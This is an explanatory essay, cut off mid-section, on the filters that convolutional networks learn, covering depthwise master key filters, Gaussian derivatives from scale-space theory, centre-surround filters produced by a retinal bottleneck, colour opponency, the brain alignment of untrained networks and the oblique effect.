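A channel is the grid of outputs that one unit passes on. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every unit has a separate grid of weights for each incoming channel, so a layer with 96 channels in and 96 out has 9,216 small grids of weights. Each one both picks out a spatial pattern and sets how much its channel counts towards the unit's total.

Depthwise-separable convolution splits these jobs into two steps:

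$$y_c(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}k_c(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v),\qquad z_m(i,j)=\sum_c W_{mc}\,y_c(i,j)$$

The first step applies a single filter $k_c$ to each incoming channel $x_c$. The second, called pointwise convolution, uses the weights $W_{mc}$ to mix the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. Splitting the convolution this way cuts the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920 for 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, which is why engineers adopted it. It also leaves only 96 spatial filters to examine, separate from the weights that mix the channels.

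ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that competes with transformers, uses this scheme in every block. A small version, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, has 6,624 depthwise filters, each 7 by 7. They do all the spatial filtering inside the blocks but make up only about 1 per cent of the network's 28 million weights.

### Sorting the filters by shape

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected depthwise filters from many networks trained on ImageNet, including MobileNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and HorNets. They gathered more than a million each of 5×5 and 7×7 filters. They left out the first layers, which are ordinary convolutions with Gabor-like filters.

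An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduced each filter to one number between 0 and 1. The filters' shapes changed continuously as this number increased, and the researchers labelled the ten most common types by eye. These were spots with a surround of the opposite sign, horizontal and vertical edge detectors, a few bar detectors, and crosses.

A filter counted as classified if it correlated at about 0.7 or higher with some shape on the spectrum. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 97 per cent of the filters met this threshold, compared with 81 per cent in HorNet Tiny and 57 per cent in a noisier network called ConvMixer. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in a filter's weights unexplained. But a random 7-by-7 filter would hardly ever reach it, because the correlation between such a filter and any given shape has a standard deviation of only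 about 0.14.

Some findings fit a universal set of filters less well. Crosses make up almost all the recognisable filters in the last layer of ConvNeXt V2, and Babaiee and colleagues know of no exact formula for them. Most networks with 5-by-5 filters also have square blobs in a corner of the grid, which seem to result from the filter size. The proportion of each filter type depended mainly on the network's design, and hardly at all on its size or which version of ImageNet it was trained on.

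### Transplanting filters between networks

The same group then proposed the master key filters hypothesis, which is that some sets of filters are general for visual data and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the images, task or network design. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues tested this by training one network, copying its depthwise filters into a second network, freezing them there and training the rest of that network on different images.

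Filters from a ConvNeXt trained on man-made objects gave the same accuracy on natural objects, 86.9 per cent, as filters trained on natural objects. Shuffling the transplanted filters across layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. In another test, a small ConvNeXt scored 55.5 per cent at identifying breeds of cats and dogs when it used filters from a HorNet trained on photographs of food, compared with 52.4 per cent when it reused filters from its own earlier training on pets.

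Filters trained on 50,000 hand-drawn sketches did even better on the pets, gaining 11.5 points compared with 3.6 for filters from ImageNet. This makes it less likely that the filters depend on something peculiar to photographs, although the sketches are still human drawings of familiar objects. The number of images matters. Filters from about 2,000 photographs of flowers lowered accuracy on food by 8.2 points, so networks do not arrive at equally useful filters "regardless" of the dataset.

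Two networks could share every spatial filter and still have quite different late features. Suppose that a channel deep in a network responds to dog snouts. A depthwise filter could detect where that response changes from left to right, and the same filter could do this for a channel that responds to car wheels. Late features are specific because of how the pointwise weights mix channels. When Babaiee and colleagues transplanted these weights instead of the depthwise filters, accuracy fell even if both networks had trained on the same images, so this test can't show whether the mixing is general too.

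### The search for a smaller set

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of filters that would keep a trained network working. They took 50 evenly spaced shapes from an autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest match of the form

$$k_c\approx a\,f+b$$

Here $f$ is one of the 50 shapes, $a$ sets its strength and sign, and $b$ is a constant added to all 49 weights. The researchers then removed the shapes one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. A second round, with extra candidates similar to the best ten, left eight shapes.

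Filters 1 to 4 are roughly differences between neighbouring positions, one each for up, down, left and right. Filters 5 and 6 are broader edge detectors, one for vertical and one for horizontal edges. Filter 7 sharpens the incoming channel slightly, and filter 8 blurs it slightly.

With only these eight shapes and no retraining, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.0 to 76.7 per cent. In the largest ConvNeXt V2, which has 49,632 depthwise filters, it fell from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent. Accuracy depended heavily on which shapes were used. Eight random filters reduced the Tiny network's accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories, and even ten evenly spaced shapes from the spectrum reached only 1.0 per cent.

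### A derivation without training data

Scale-space theory goes back to work by Taizo Iijima in 1962 and Jan Koenderink in 1984. An object looks larger or smaller depending on its distance, so a visual system that knows nothing about a scene in advance has to examine it at several levels of detail. Blurring removes the finer levels. The theory starts from assumptions about how blurring should behave:

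- It is linear, so blurring the sum of two images gives the sum of the two blurred images.
- It treats every position, direction and size alike, and two blurs in a row are equivalent to one larger blur.
- It creates no new structure. A local bright spot never gets brighter, and a local dark spot never gets darker.

Linearity and equal treatment of positions mean that the blur must be a convolution with some fixed pattern $g$. A convolution with a symmetric pattern changes only the strength of the waves that make up the image. Let $\hat g(\omega;s)$ be the fraction of a wave of frequency $\omega$ that survives a blur of amount $s$. Since successive blurs add up, $\hat g(\omega;s_1+s_2)=\hat g(\omega;s_1)\,\hat g(\omega;s_2)$, so the fraction falls exponentially as $s$ grows. Because no size is special, the exponent must be a power of the frequency:

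$$\hat g(\omega;s)=e^{-c\,s\,\omega^{p}}$$

The assumption about new structure fixes $p$. If $p$ is greater than 2, the pattern $g$ has negative parts, and blurring a sharp edge adds faint ripples beside it. If $p$ is less than 2, $g$ has such long tails that a distant bright area can make a small local peak brighter. Only $p=2$ avoids both problems, and it corresponds to a two-dimensional Gaussian:

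$$g(x,y;\sigma)=\frac{1}{2\pi s}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2s}\right),\qquad s=\sigma^2$$

The brightness $L$ of the image then spreads like heat as the blur increases:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac12\left(\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial y^2}\right)$$

At the top of a bright spot neither second derivative is positive, so the spot can only fade.

Edges are places where brightness changes quickly, so the next step is to measure the slope of the blurred image. Blurring an image and then taking its horizontal slope gives the same result as convolving the original image with the slope of the Gaussian:

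$$g_x(x,y;\sigma)=-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\,g(x,y;\sigma)$$

This filter is positive on the left, negative on the right and fades in all directions. It looks like a Gabor filter with only two stripes. The slopes of the image obey the same heat equation as the image, so increasing the blur does not create new structure in them either. The same reasoning applies to higher derivatives, which detect bars and spots.

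Shared design could still explain a match between these filters and trained networks. Linearity and equal treatment of positions define a convolution, so every convolutional layer meets both conditions automatically. Animal vision does not fully meet them. Primates, for example, see far more finely at the centre of gaze than elsewhere.

The theory also covers only the first stage of filtering. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, point out that nobody had derived a need for Gaussian derivatives in later layers. The assumptions don't determine how many derivatives a network should use, or at what sizes, and the number eight came from the search instead.

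### Comparing the formula with a learned filter

To compare shapes, Lindeberg and colleagues measured each filter's spread, the average squared distance of its weights from their centre. They ignored the signs and let larger weights count for more. The ideal edge detector $g_x$ has a horizontal spread of

$$\frac{\int |x|^3 e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx}{\int |x|\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx}=2\sigma^2$$

and a vertical spread of $\sigma^2$. Whatever its size, it should therefore spread twice as far across the edge as along it, in these squared units. Learned filter 5 has spreads of 3.847 and 1.848, a ratio of 2.08. For filter 6, which detects horizontal edges, the ratio is 2.05.

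The agreement depends heavily on the filter's outermost weights. The table compares the middle row of filter 5 with the formula at $\sigma=1$, scaled so that the two match one step left of the centre.

| Steps from the centre | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Formula | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

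The two are close near the centre, but the learned filter does not fade out at the edges. The spread is calculated from squared distances, so even small outer weights contribute heavily, and the leftmost and rightmost columns account for about two thirds of the filter's horizontal spread. When Lindeberg and colleagues repeated the measurement with less influence from the edges, the spreads dropped to 1.732 and 0.320. Their ratio is 5.4, while the continuous formula predicts 3.

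Part of that mismatch arises because the formula describes a smooth surface, while the filter is only seven positions wide. Fitting a version of the Gaussian designed for grids gave filter 5 a $\sigma$ of 1.107 horizontally and 0.945 vertically, and filter 6 a $\sigma$ of 0.900 and 0.889. The two values would be equal for a perfectly round Gaussian. The edge detectors therefore resemble Gaussian derivatives, but the ratio of 2.08 was so close to 2 partly by luck.

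The smaller filters fit less well. For filter 4, the estimate of vertical blur ranged from 0 to 0.46 of a grid step, depending on the fitting method.

### Accuracy with learned, idealised and random filters

Lindeberg and colleagues also put the idealised filters into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, first in an already trained network without further training, and then in a network trained for 300 rounds with the filters frozen. The table also includes the results of the earlier search for comparison.

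| Depthwise filters | Accuracy without retraining (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,624 learned filters | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Eight learned shapes | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Eight idealised shapes | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Eight random filters | 0.1 | No result |

Without retraining, the network scores 11 points lower with the formulas than with the learned shapes, so the small differences between them affect performance when the other weights have adapted to the learned shapes. After training, the network with the idealised filters scores only a quarter of a point below the original. However, learned filters contributed to this result, because the researchers used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight shapes to put in each of the 6,624 places. The other weights also started from earlier training.

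The empty cell in the table is a bigger problem, because networks can do well with random spatial filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the spatial filters of several networks at their random starting values and trained the rest. Networks with pointwise layers after the spatial filters, including MobileNets, lost only 3 to 8 points on ImageNet, while ResNet-18, which lacks such layers, lost 35 points.

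The reason is that a pointwise layer can add up the outputs of many random filters, and such a sum can act like almost any filter the network needs. When Gavrikov and Keuper added enough of these mixtures to a version of ResNet-18, it scored 72.5 per cent with random filters, compared with 72.6 per cent for the normally trained network. Instead of random filters, the networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) use a fixed set of 16 edge filters, each 3 by 3, and training adjusts only the mixing weights.

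A good score after training is therefore weak evidence that a network needs these eight filters, though it may still need something they have in common. On CIFAR-10, random filters hurt performance more as filter size grew, because large learned filters concentrate their weight near the centre while random ones spread it evenly. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that this concentration matters more than any particular pattern. A fairer comparison for a 7-by-7 filter would be a random filter with most of its weight near the centre.

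The same doubt applies to the results on small datasets. A small ConvNeXt identified 77.7 per cent of flowers correctly with the eight frozen filters, and 66.0 per cent when it learned its own filters from about 2,000 photographs. The frozen filters may have done better because their shapes suit images well. But Gavrikov and Keuper found that frozen random filters can also reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples. Overfitting is most severe when there are few examples.

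The test without retraining is better evidence of what networks learn because the other weights could not adjust to the new filters. In that test, eight learned shapes preserved most of the accuracy, while eight random ones destroyed it.

### Traces of the pixel grid

Scale-space theory treats all directions alike, but the learned edge detectors line up closely with the rows and columns of the grid. The preferred angles of neurons in V1, by contrast, span the full range. Filters 1 to 4 are also off centre by 0.56 to 0.69 of a grid step, which corresponds to four image pixels in the first blocks and more in later ones. The continuous theory has no grid, so it does not account for these offsets.

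A simple explanation for the offsets is that the smallest possible edge detector subtracts one position from its neighbour, so its centre lies on the border between them, half a step from the middle of a 7-by-7 filter. These filters are useful in pairs. One can compute the difference between a position and its right-hand neighbour, and the other the difference between that position and its left-hand neighbour. Their average gives the slope at the position, and subtracting one from the other gives the curvature, which detects bars.

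The alignment with rows and columns need not limit the network either. A horizontal and a vertical derivative can be combined into a derivative in any direction $\varphi$:

$$g_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;g_x+\sin\varphi\;g_y$$

At 30 degrees, this means adding 0.87 times the horizontal derivative to 0.50 times the vertical one. Because the Gaussian is round, the result is exactly the same edge detector turned by 30 degrees.

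Lindeberg and colleagues warn against applying this formula to individual filters in these networks, because it requires both derivatives to act on the same input, whereas each filter in a depthwise layer acts on its own channel. They therefore regard the formula as a rough description of what the whole population of filters can do. Curvature along a diagonal also requires a mixed derivative, taken first in one direction and then in the other. None of the eight filters computes this derivative, so they suggest adding a ninth that does.

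The formula shows that two directions are enough, but any two at right angles would work, so it doesn't explain why networks learn the directions of the rows and columns. The grid is the obvious explanation, but the images could also be responsible, since photographs contain many vertical and horizontal lines. Training the same network on photographs rotated by 45 degrees would help separate these explanations, because the learned directions should rotate too only if they come from the images.

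### Whether any small filter would fit

Low-order derivatives describe small filters so easily that some resemblance is almost guaranteed. If the incoming channel $x$ changes smoothly over the few positions that a filter covers, the output of any filter $k$ is approximately

$$x\sum k(u,v)+\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}\sum u\,k(u,v)+\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}\sum v\,k(u,v)+\dots$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. Every small filter thus measures some mixture of the local value, the slopes and the curvatures. The learned filters come in fairly pure types, which needs explaining because a smooth filter chosen at random would usually mix a blob with a slope at some arbitrary angle. The random filters in the replacement test do not settle the matter, because their weights were unlikely to be smooth. Random smooth filters would be a much stronger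 control.

Most of the 6,624 filters are also very simple. In the idealised version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, Lindeberg and colleagues used the blurring filter in 4,176 places and the sharpening filter in 915. The learned versions have central weights of 0.92 and 0.98, respectively, and no other weight larger than 0.16. About three quarters of the filters therefore do little more than copy their input, apart from the added constant. On such a coarse grid, a narrow Gaussian is hard to tell from any other narrow bump, so the stronger evidence for the theory comes from the remaining quarter, the edge detectors, especially the broader ones.

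The search was less general than the word "universal" suggests. It could find only shapes on the autoencoder's spectrum, and removing candidates one at a time finds one good set but does not rule out others. Babaiee and colleagues found a similar eight in ConvNeXt V2 Pico, but this is a smaller network of the same family. For HorNet, they tested the eight filters from ConvNeXt instead of searching for a new set. Those filters worked reasonably well, giving 76.0 per cent accuracy compared with the original 82.3, and 81.8 per cent after training. But ten evenly spaced shapes, which were useless in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, gave HorNet 66.3 per cent, so the two designs do not depend on exactly the same shapes.

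All these networks also use depthwise convolution. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in the later filters of ordinary convolutional networks, perhaps because each of those filters mixes spatial and channel information. Transformers have no comparable filters in most of their layers. The evidence for the eight filters therefore covers only one way of building networks. Separate searches in HorNet and in networks trained on sketches would test whether even that design always leads to the same eight.

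## Centre-surround filters and the effect of a narrow optic nerve

In primates, centre-surround filters process an image before edge detectors do. The optic nerve consists of fibres from ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Most ganglion cells compare a small spot of the image with the ring around it. ON cells fire more when the centre is brighter than the surround, and OFF cells fire more when it is darker. Neither kind has much preference for the angle of an edge, and sharp tuning to angle becomes common only in V1.

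Networks like AlexNet have no centre-surround stage and learn edge filters in their first layer. If images alone determined the best first filter, the retina and AlexNet should have the same one. Neuroscientists had explained the retina and V1 separately, for example by proposing that the retina limits its use of synapses and V1 limits its nerve impulses, but it was unclear why the two should limit different things.

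### A network with a retina and a cortex

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, looked for the explanation in the optic nerve. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, while the eye has roughly a hundred times as many light receptors.

They built a convolutional network in two parts and trained both together. The "retina" had a layer of 32 channels, followed by an output layer of 1, 2, 4 or 32 channels. The "cortex" had zero to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two non-convolutional layers that classified the image. All the convolutional filters were 9 by 9. The network learned to sort greyscale copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, such as trucks and frogs. They trained each version of the network ten times, starting from different random weights.

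A unit's receptive field was measured as how much a small change to each pixel of a blank image would alter the unit's output. With 32 channels at the retinal output, most of the receptive fields there were oriented, as in ordinary networks. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, they were centre-surround, and oriented ones appeared in the first layer of the model's cortex instead.

Lindsey and colleagues measured how round each filter was by showing it bars at every angle and dividing its strongest response by its response to the bar at right angles to that one. A perfectly round filter would score 1. In networks with one retinal channel and two cortical layers, the retinal filters averaged 1.56 and those in the first cortical layer averaged 3.05. Filters made of random noise averaged 1.97, so the retinal filters were rounder on average than random ones.

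The oriented units mostly took input from centre-surround units lying in a row, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple cells, although the network's design did not force this wiring. When the researchers added a second narrow layer to represent the relay station between eye and cortex, that layer also developed centre-surround filters, and the oriented filters appeared one layer later.

All the neurons in a convolutional channel share one filter, so removing channels reduces the variety of filters as well as the number of neurons. To separate the two effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every neuron at the retinal output learn its own filter while keeping the number of neurons low. This version had too many weights to train from scratch, so they started from a trained network without a bottleneck and replaced its retina. Centre-surround filters still emerged, and the neurons formed two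 groups that resembled ON and OFF cells.

### Why the filters are round and have a surround

If the retina can send only one filtered copy of the image and uses a vertical-edge filter, the output along a straight horizontal edge is zero, and later layers cannot recover that edge. A round filter responds to borders at every angle. The cortex can add up its outputs along a vertical line to detect vertical edges, and along a horizontal line to detect horizontal ones. With 32 channels, the retina can have separate filters for different angles, so no single filter has to respond to all of them.

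That explains why the filters are round but not why they have a surround, since a plain copy of the pixels would also treat all angles alike. In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues derived the surround from a trade-off between accuracy and energy. Their model retina has to send a signal from which a decoder can reconstruct the image, and every impulse uses energy.

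In the simplest version, the image is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency $k$ has power $S(k)$, the retina multiplies it by $F(k)$, and the neurons add noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The benefit of sending this wave, minus its cost, is

$$\frac{|F|^2S^2}{\sigma^2+|F|^2S}-\lambda\left(|F|^2S+\sigma^2\right)$$

The fraction is the part of the wave's power that the decoder recovers. The bracket is the average squared activity, and $\lambda$ sets its price. Setting the derivative with respect to $|F|^2$ to zero gives the best filter:

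$$|F(k)|^2=\frac{1}{Q(k)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}-\frac{1}{Q(k)}\right),\qquad Q(k)=\frac{\sqrt{S(k)}}{\sigma}$$

If the bracket is negative, the retina should not send the wave at all. In natural images $S$ falls roughly as $1/k^2$, so $1/Q$ grows in proportion to $k$ and the solution becomes

$$|F(k)|^2\propto k\,(k_{\max}-k)$$

This is zero at $k=0$, rises to a peak at half of $k_{\max}$ and returns to zero at $k_{\max}$. The retina should weaken the coarsest waves, which are so strong that sending them in full would take many impulses, and remove the finest ones, which are too weak compared with the noise. Since $F(0)=0$, the filter's weights add up to zero, so a positive centre needs a negative surround. The formula sets the strength of each wave but not where its peaks fall. If all the waves have a peak at the same point, and their strengths are the same in every direction, the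 filter is compact and round.

If there are fewer ganglion cells than receptors, the cells cannot distinguish the finest waves from coarser ones. The best filter then leaves out those fine waves too, which widens the receptive field. But the surround appears even with one ganglion cell per receptor, so in this theory it does not require a shortage of nerve fibres.

The "bottleneck" in Lindsey and colleagues' network also had at least as many outputs as the image had pixels: one per pixel with one channel, and four per pixel with four channels. It was narrow only compared with the 32 channels before and after it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the important factor is the expansion from a small number of neurons to a much larger one.

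The two accounts differ on whether a penalty on activity is enough to produce centre-surround filters. Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli reported in 2011 that a network that encodes noisy images under such a penalty learns centre-surround filters, and that it learns edge detectors when the noise is removed. Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to their network with the wide retina, but its filters stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed it to do the task. It is unclear why the results differ, because their network had to name objects rather than preserve the image, and there were other differences too.

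Ocko and colleagues also applied their theory to moving scenes. When the theory penalises cells in proportion to their firing rate, two types of cell can encode a scene with less firing than one type. The best pair consists of many cells with small receptive fields and slow responses, and fewer cells with large receptive fields and fast responses. This pair closely resembles the midget and parasol cells of the primate retina, which make up about 52 and 16 per cent of its ganglion cells. The match is better evidence for the theory than a match to the surround alone, because it involves several properties that the researchers did not set separately.

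### Mouse and primate retinas

Adding cortical layers also brought the retina's output closer to a linear filtering of the image, meaning a weighted sum of pixels. With one retinal channel and four cortical layers, a linear filter explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the output. The original image was easier to reconstruct from the output of these retinas, but the object categories were harder to separate.

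A network with a shallow cortex has few layers there to identify the object, so its retina has to begin that processing, even if this discards information. A deep cortex can do the processing itself and benefits from receiving a more faithful copy of the image.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the retinas of different animals differ for the same reason. In the mouse, the most common type of ganglion cell makes up about 13 per cent of the total and is a nonlinear detector that probably helps the animal notice predators overhead. Primates have a much larger visual cortex, and their most common type is the nearly linear midget cell. It makes up about half of all their ganglion cells and over 95 per cent of those in the central retina.

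The comparison is suggestive, but mice also have nearly linear cells and primates have nonlinear ones, including parasol cells. Mice and primates use their eyes for different things, while all the networks had the same task. Recordings from complete sets of ganglion cells in many species, responding to the same natural scenes, would be a better test. Still, the networks learned different computations from identical pictures, so the structure of images cannot by itself determine what a retina should compute.

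### Colour opponency

A similar comparison occurs in colour vision. Some cells in the primate relay station, called colour-opponent cells, respond more to red light and less to green, or the reverse, and others do the same with blue and yellow. In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) trained the network of Lindsey and colleagues on colour images to see whether it would develop colour-opponent cells.

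A unit counted as colour-opponent if some hues raised its output above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that response. Nearly all units at the retinal output were colour-opponent when that output had one channel, but the proportion was much lower when it had more. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent, meaning that some striped patterns raised their output above the level for black and others lowered it.

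*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) is a later, larger study of 2,490 networks in nine settings. The table gives its main controls.

| Change to the network or images | Colour opponency at the retinal output | Spatial opponency at the retinal output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random weights, no training | None | None |
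| Red, green and blue channels shuffled at random | Almost all gone | Remains |
| Photographs of house numbers | Low, rises slightly with a narrow output | Common, rises with a narrow output |
| ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels | Rises only for very narrow outputs | Rises only for very narrow outputs |

The networks have to learn opponency, and they learn colour opponency only if colours carry consistent information. The results on house numbers suggest that the task also matters, since colour helps little in reading a digit.

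The colours that a network contrasts depend partly on how its images encode colour. The networks mostly contrasted green with magenta, which are extremes of the red-green-blue format. When Harris and colleagues rotated all the hues by 90 degrees, the most common preferences moved to the nearest extremes of that format. Similarly, opponent cells in the monkey's relay station follow the responses of its three types of colour receptor. An animal with an ultraviolet receptor could therefore contrast colours in the same general way but use different pairs.

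These results are better evidence that a bottleneck affects opponency than that it affects centre-surround shapes, because edge filters are spatially opponent too. Harris and colleagues used a network with four retinal channels as an illustration. Three of its four retinal filters looked like edge detectors, and the fourth looked centre-surround but failed the test for opponency. Most units in the first cortical layer also failed this test when the bottleneck was narrow, whereas V1 neurons typically have opposing zones. The ImageNet networks are a poor test of whether the effect extends to larger pictures, because they classified only 5 to 20 per cent of images correctly.

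Gabor-like and centre-surround filters both appear in networks that learn from recordings of neurons instead of labels. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes networks that predict responses in the visual cortex of mice and monkeys. Their first layer has 16 filters, including both types, and their second has 320. This fits the idea of an expansion after a narrow stage, but the animals' retinas had already shaped the responses that the networks learned to predict.

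### How much the design supplies without training

A bottleneck changes what a network learns, but a network's design can also affect how well it matches the brain before training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner studied this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer), all with random weights.

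They progressively widened the last layer, adding orders of magnitude more random features, and then fitted a linear combination of these features to each brain signal. The signals came from single neurons in monkey V4 and IT and from brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. All three designs predicted the signals better as the last layer widened, but the convolutional networks improved far more than the transformers and fully connected networks, which remained much weaker at equal width. In monkey IT, the best convolutional networks sometimes rivalled an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In people, they came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70 per cent of its performance in higher areas.

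Two changes removed most of the convolutional advantage. Shuffling the pixels, so that each filter combined scattered points instead of neighbouring ones, made the predictions worse and reduced the benefit of extra width. Removing the step that replaces negative outputs with zero also made the predictions worse, and extra width then did not help. Without this step, a stack of layers is equivalent to one linear filter, and adding units only produces more weighted sums of the same pixels.

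In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) accept that structure alone can help to explain the match. But only the network is untrained, since the fitting step still uses brain data and has a great many features to draw on. Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with frozen random filters did well for a similar reason. The best untrained network of Kazemian and colleagues matched the brain well but was far worse than AlexNet at recognising scenes.

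How well random weights work seems to depend on the brain area and the animal. Farahat (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that random convolutional networks, if complex enough, predict early visual cortex well but not late. In mice, *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?* found that random weights were as useful as trained ones in all the areas it covered. That could mean that mouse vision needs little learning, or that object recognition is the wrong training task for a model of mouse vision.

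Researchers can also put information into a network's design. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional designs that match the brain. With random weights, these designs matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did. But the search used brain data to choose the designs, so they already contained some of the information that networks usually get from training.

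A stronger claim, that a small untrained network can match V1 better than its trained counterpart, has not held up. Leutenegger made the claim in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, but has since traced the result to how the analysis handled the brain scans (*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, 2026). Some voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, give high readings whatever the picture. If the analysis does not remove this pattern, which all the pictures share, two pictures seem alike whenever both produce a strong overall response. The untrained network had a strong shared pattern of its own, so it appeared to match the brain.

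Removing the shared pattern reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a second set of scans, from eight people, the untrained network led by 0.116 with raw readings but trailed by 0.012 with the standard correction. When Leutenegger fitted the features to each voxel instead, the trained network was ahead in both sets.

Kazemian and colleagues also fitted their features to each brain signal, and the shared pattern does not affect that method. Leutenegger did not test their very wide networks, but another of Leutenegger's findings is more relevant to their results. Two simple maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast, predicted V1 better than any of the small networks did. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.106 for the maps and 0.086 for the best network. A good score in early visual cortex may therefore require little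 more than information about where an image is bright and where it has contrast.

### The best solution under a constraint

Centre-surround filters disappear from the retinal output when the bottleneck is removed, so by the usual test they are a product of the network's design. That does not make them an accident, because a feature can depend on a constraint and still be a good solution to it. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar body shapes because both have to move fast through water. The shape would be pointless on land, but it works well for almost any large, fast swimmer.

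For a visual feature, the equivalent claim is that no other filter does better under a given limit, such as a fixed number of channels or a penalty on each impulse. This can be true even if the feature disappears when the limit is removed. As with edge detectors and limited energy, the feature would be fundamental only if every good visual system faced that limit. AlexNet has no narrow optic nerve and recognises objects without a centre-surround stage, so vision in general does not require such a stage.

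The evidence that centre-surround filters are the best solution when activity or channel width is limited is good but incomplete. Ocko and colleagues proved which filter is best for reconstructing an image under a penalty on activity. Lindsey and colleagues showed which filters a network learns when it must name objects through a narrow channel, but training does not always find the best solution. A direct test would be to fix oriented filters in the narrow layer, train the rest of the network and see whether accuracy falls.

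All vertebrates inherited the same basic retina, so finding centre-surround cells in both fish and monkeys is little evidence of how widely the limit applies. The horseshoe crab is more informative because its compound eyes evolved separately. In the 1950s Haldan Keffer Hartline and his colleagues showed that light on one facet of its eye weakens the response of neighbouring facets, which has much the same effect as a surround. Each facet sends its impulses along its own nerve fibre, so a shortage of fibres is an unlikely explanation. The crab's eye fits better with the theory of Ocko and colleagues, in which a surround saves energy even when every receptor has its own output cell.

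## Sensitivity to vertical and horizontal lines, and the effect of the training images

People notice a small tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one. Psychologists call this the oblique effect. Henderson and Serences (2021) point out in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set* that it also occurs in cats, goldfish and octopuses. Octopus eyes evolved separately from ours, so common descent is an unlikely explanation. The effect may instead come from the environment, since octopuses also live with gravity and natural scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones.

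According to the efficient coding hypothesis, a brain with limited resources should devote most of them to what it sees most often. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) predicts from this that the smallest tilt an observer can detect should be inversely proportional to how common the orientation is. If vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, people should be able to detect tilts half as large near vertical as near diagonal. The prediction fits human performance closely.

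It also requires more neurons, with narrower tuning, for common orientations. Recordings from macaque V1 have given conflicting results on whether neurons are unevenly distributed across orientations. *Orientation anisotropies in macaque visual areas* (Fang, Cai and Lu, 2022) used optical imaging, which maps activity across a whole patch of cortex instead of sampling single neurons, and found an uneven distribution in both V1 and V4.

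This evidence is correlational, and the sensitivity to vertical and horizontal lines could have other causes. An animal's eye movements and sense of balance also have horizontal and vertical axes, and a network has a square grid of pixels. Testing whether the images are responsible requires changing them.

### Training on rotated photographs

Henderson and Serences trained VGG-16 convolutional networks on three versions of ImageNet: upright, rotated by 22.5 degrees and rotated by 45 degrees. They trained four networks on each version, starting from different random weights. They showed the photographs in a round window with a soft border, because a rectangular frame would have added vertical and horizontal edges. They also left out the usual mirror-flipping of training images, which would have turned a 22.5-degree tilt into a tilt the other way.

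They then tested the networks with 8,640 images, 48 at each of 180 angles. To make one, they turned a photograph by a random amount, kept only the detail near one orientation and scrambled its phases. For each unit they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how well its response distinguishes an angle from nearby ones:

$$F_i(\theta)=\frac{\big(f_i'(\theta)\big)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

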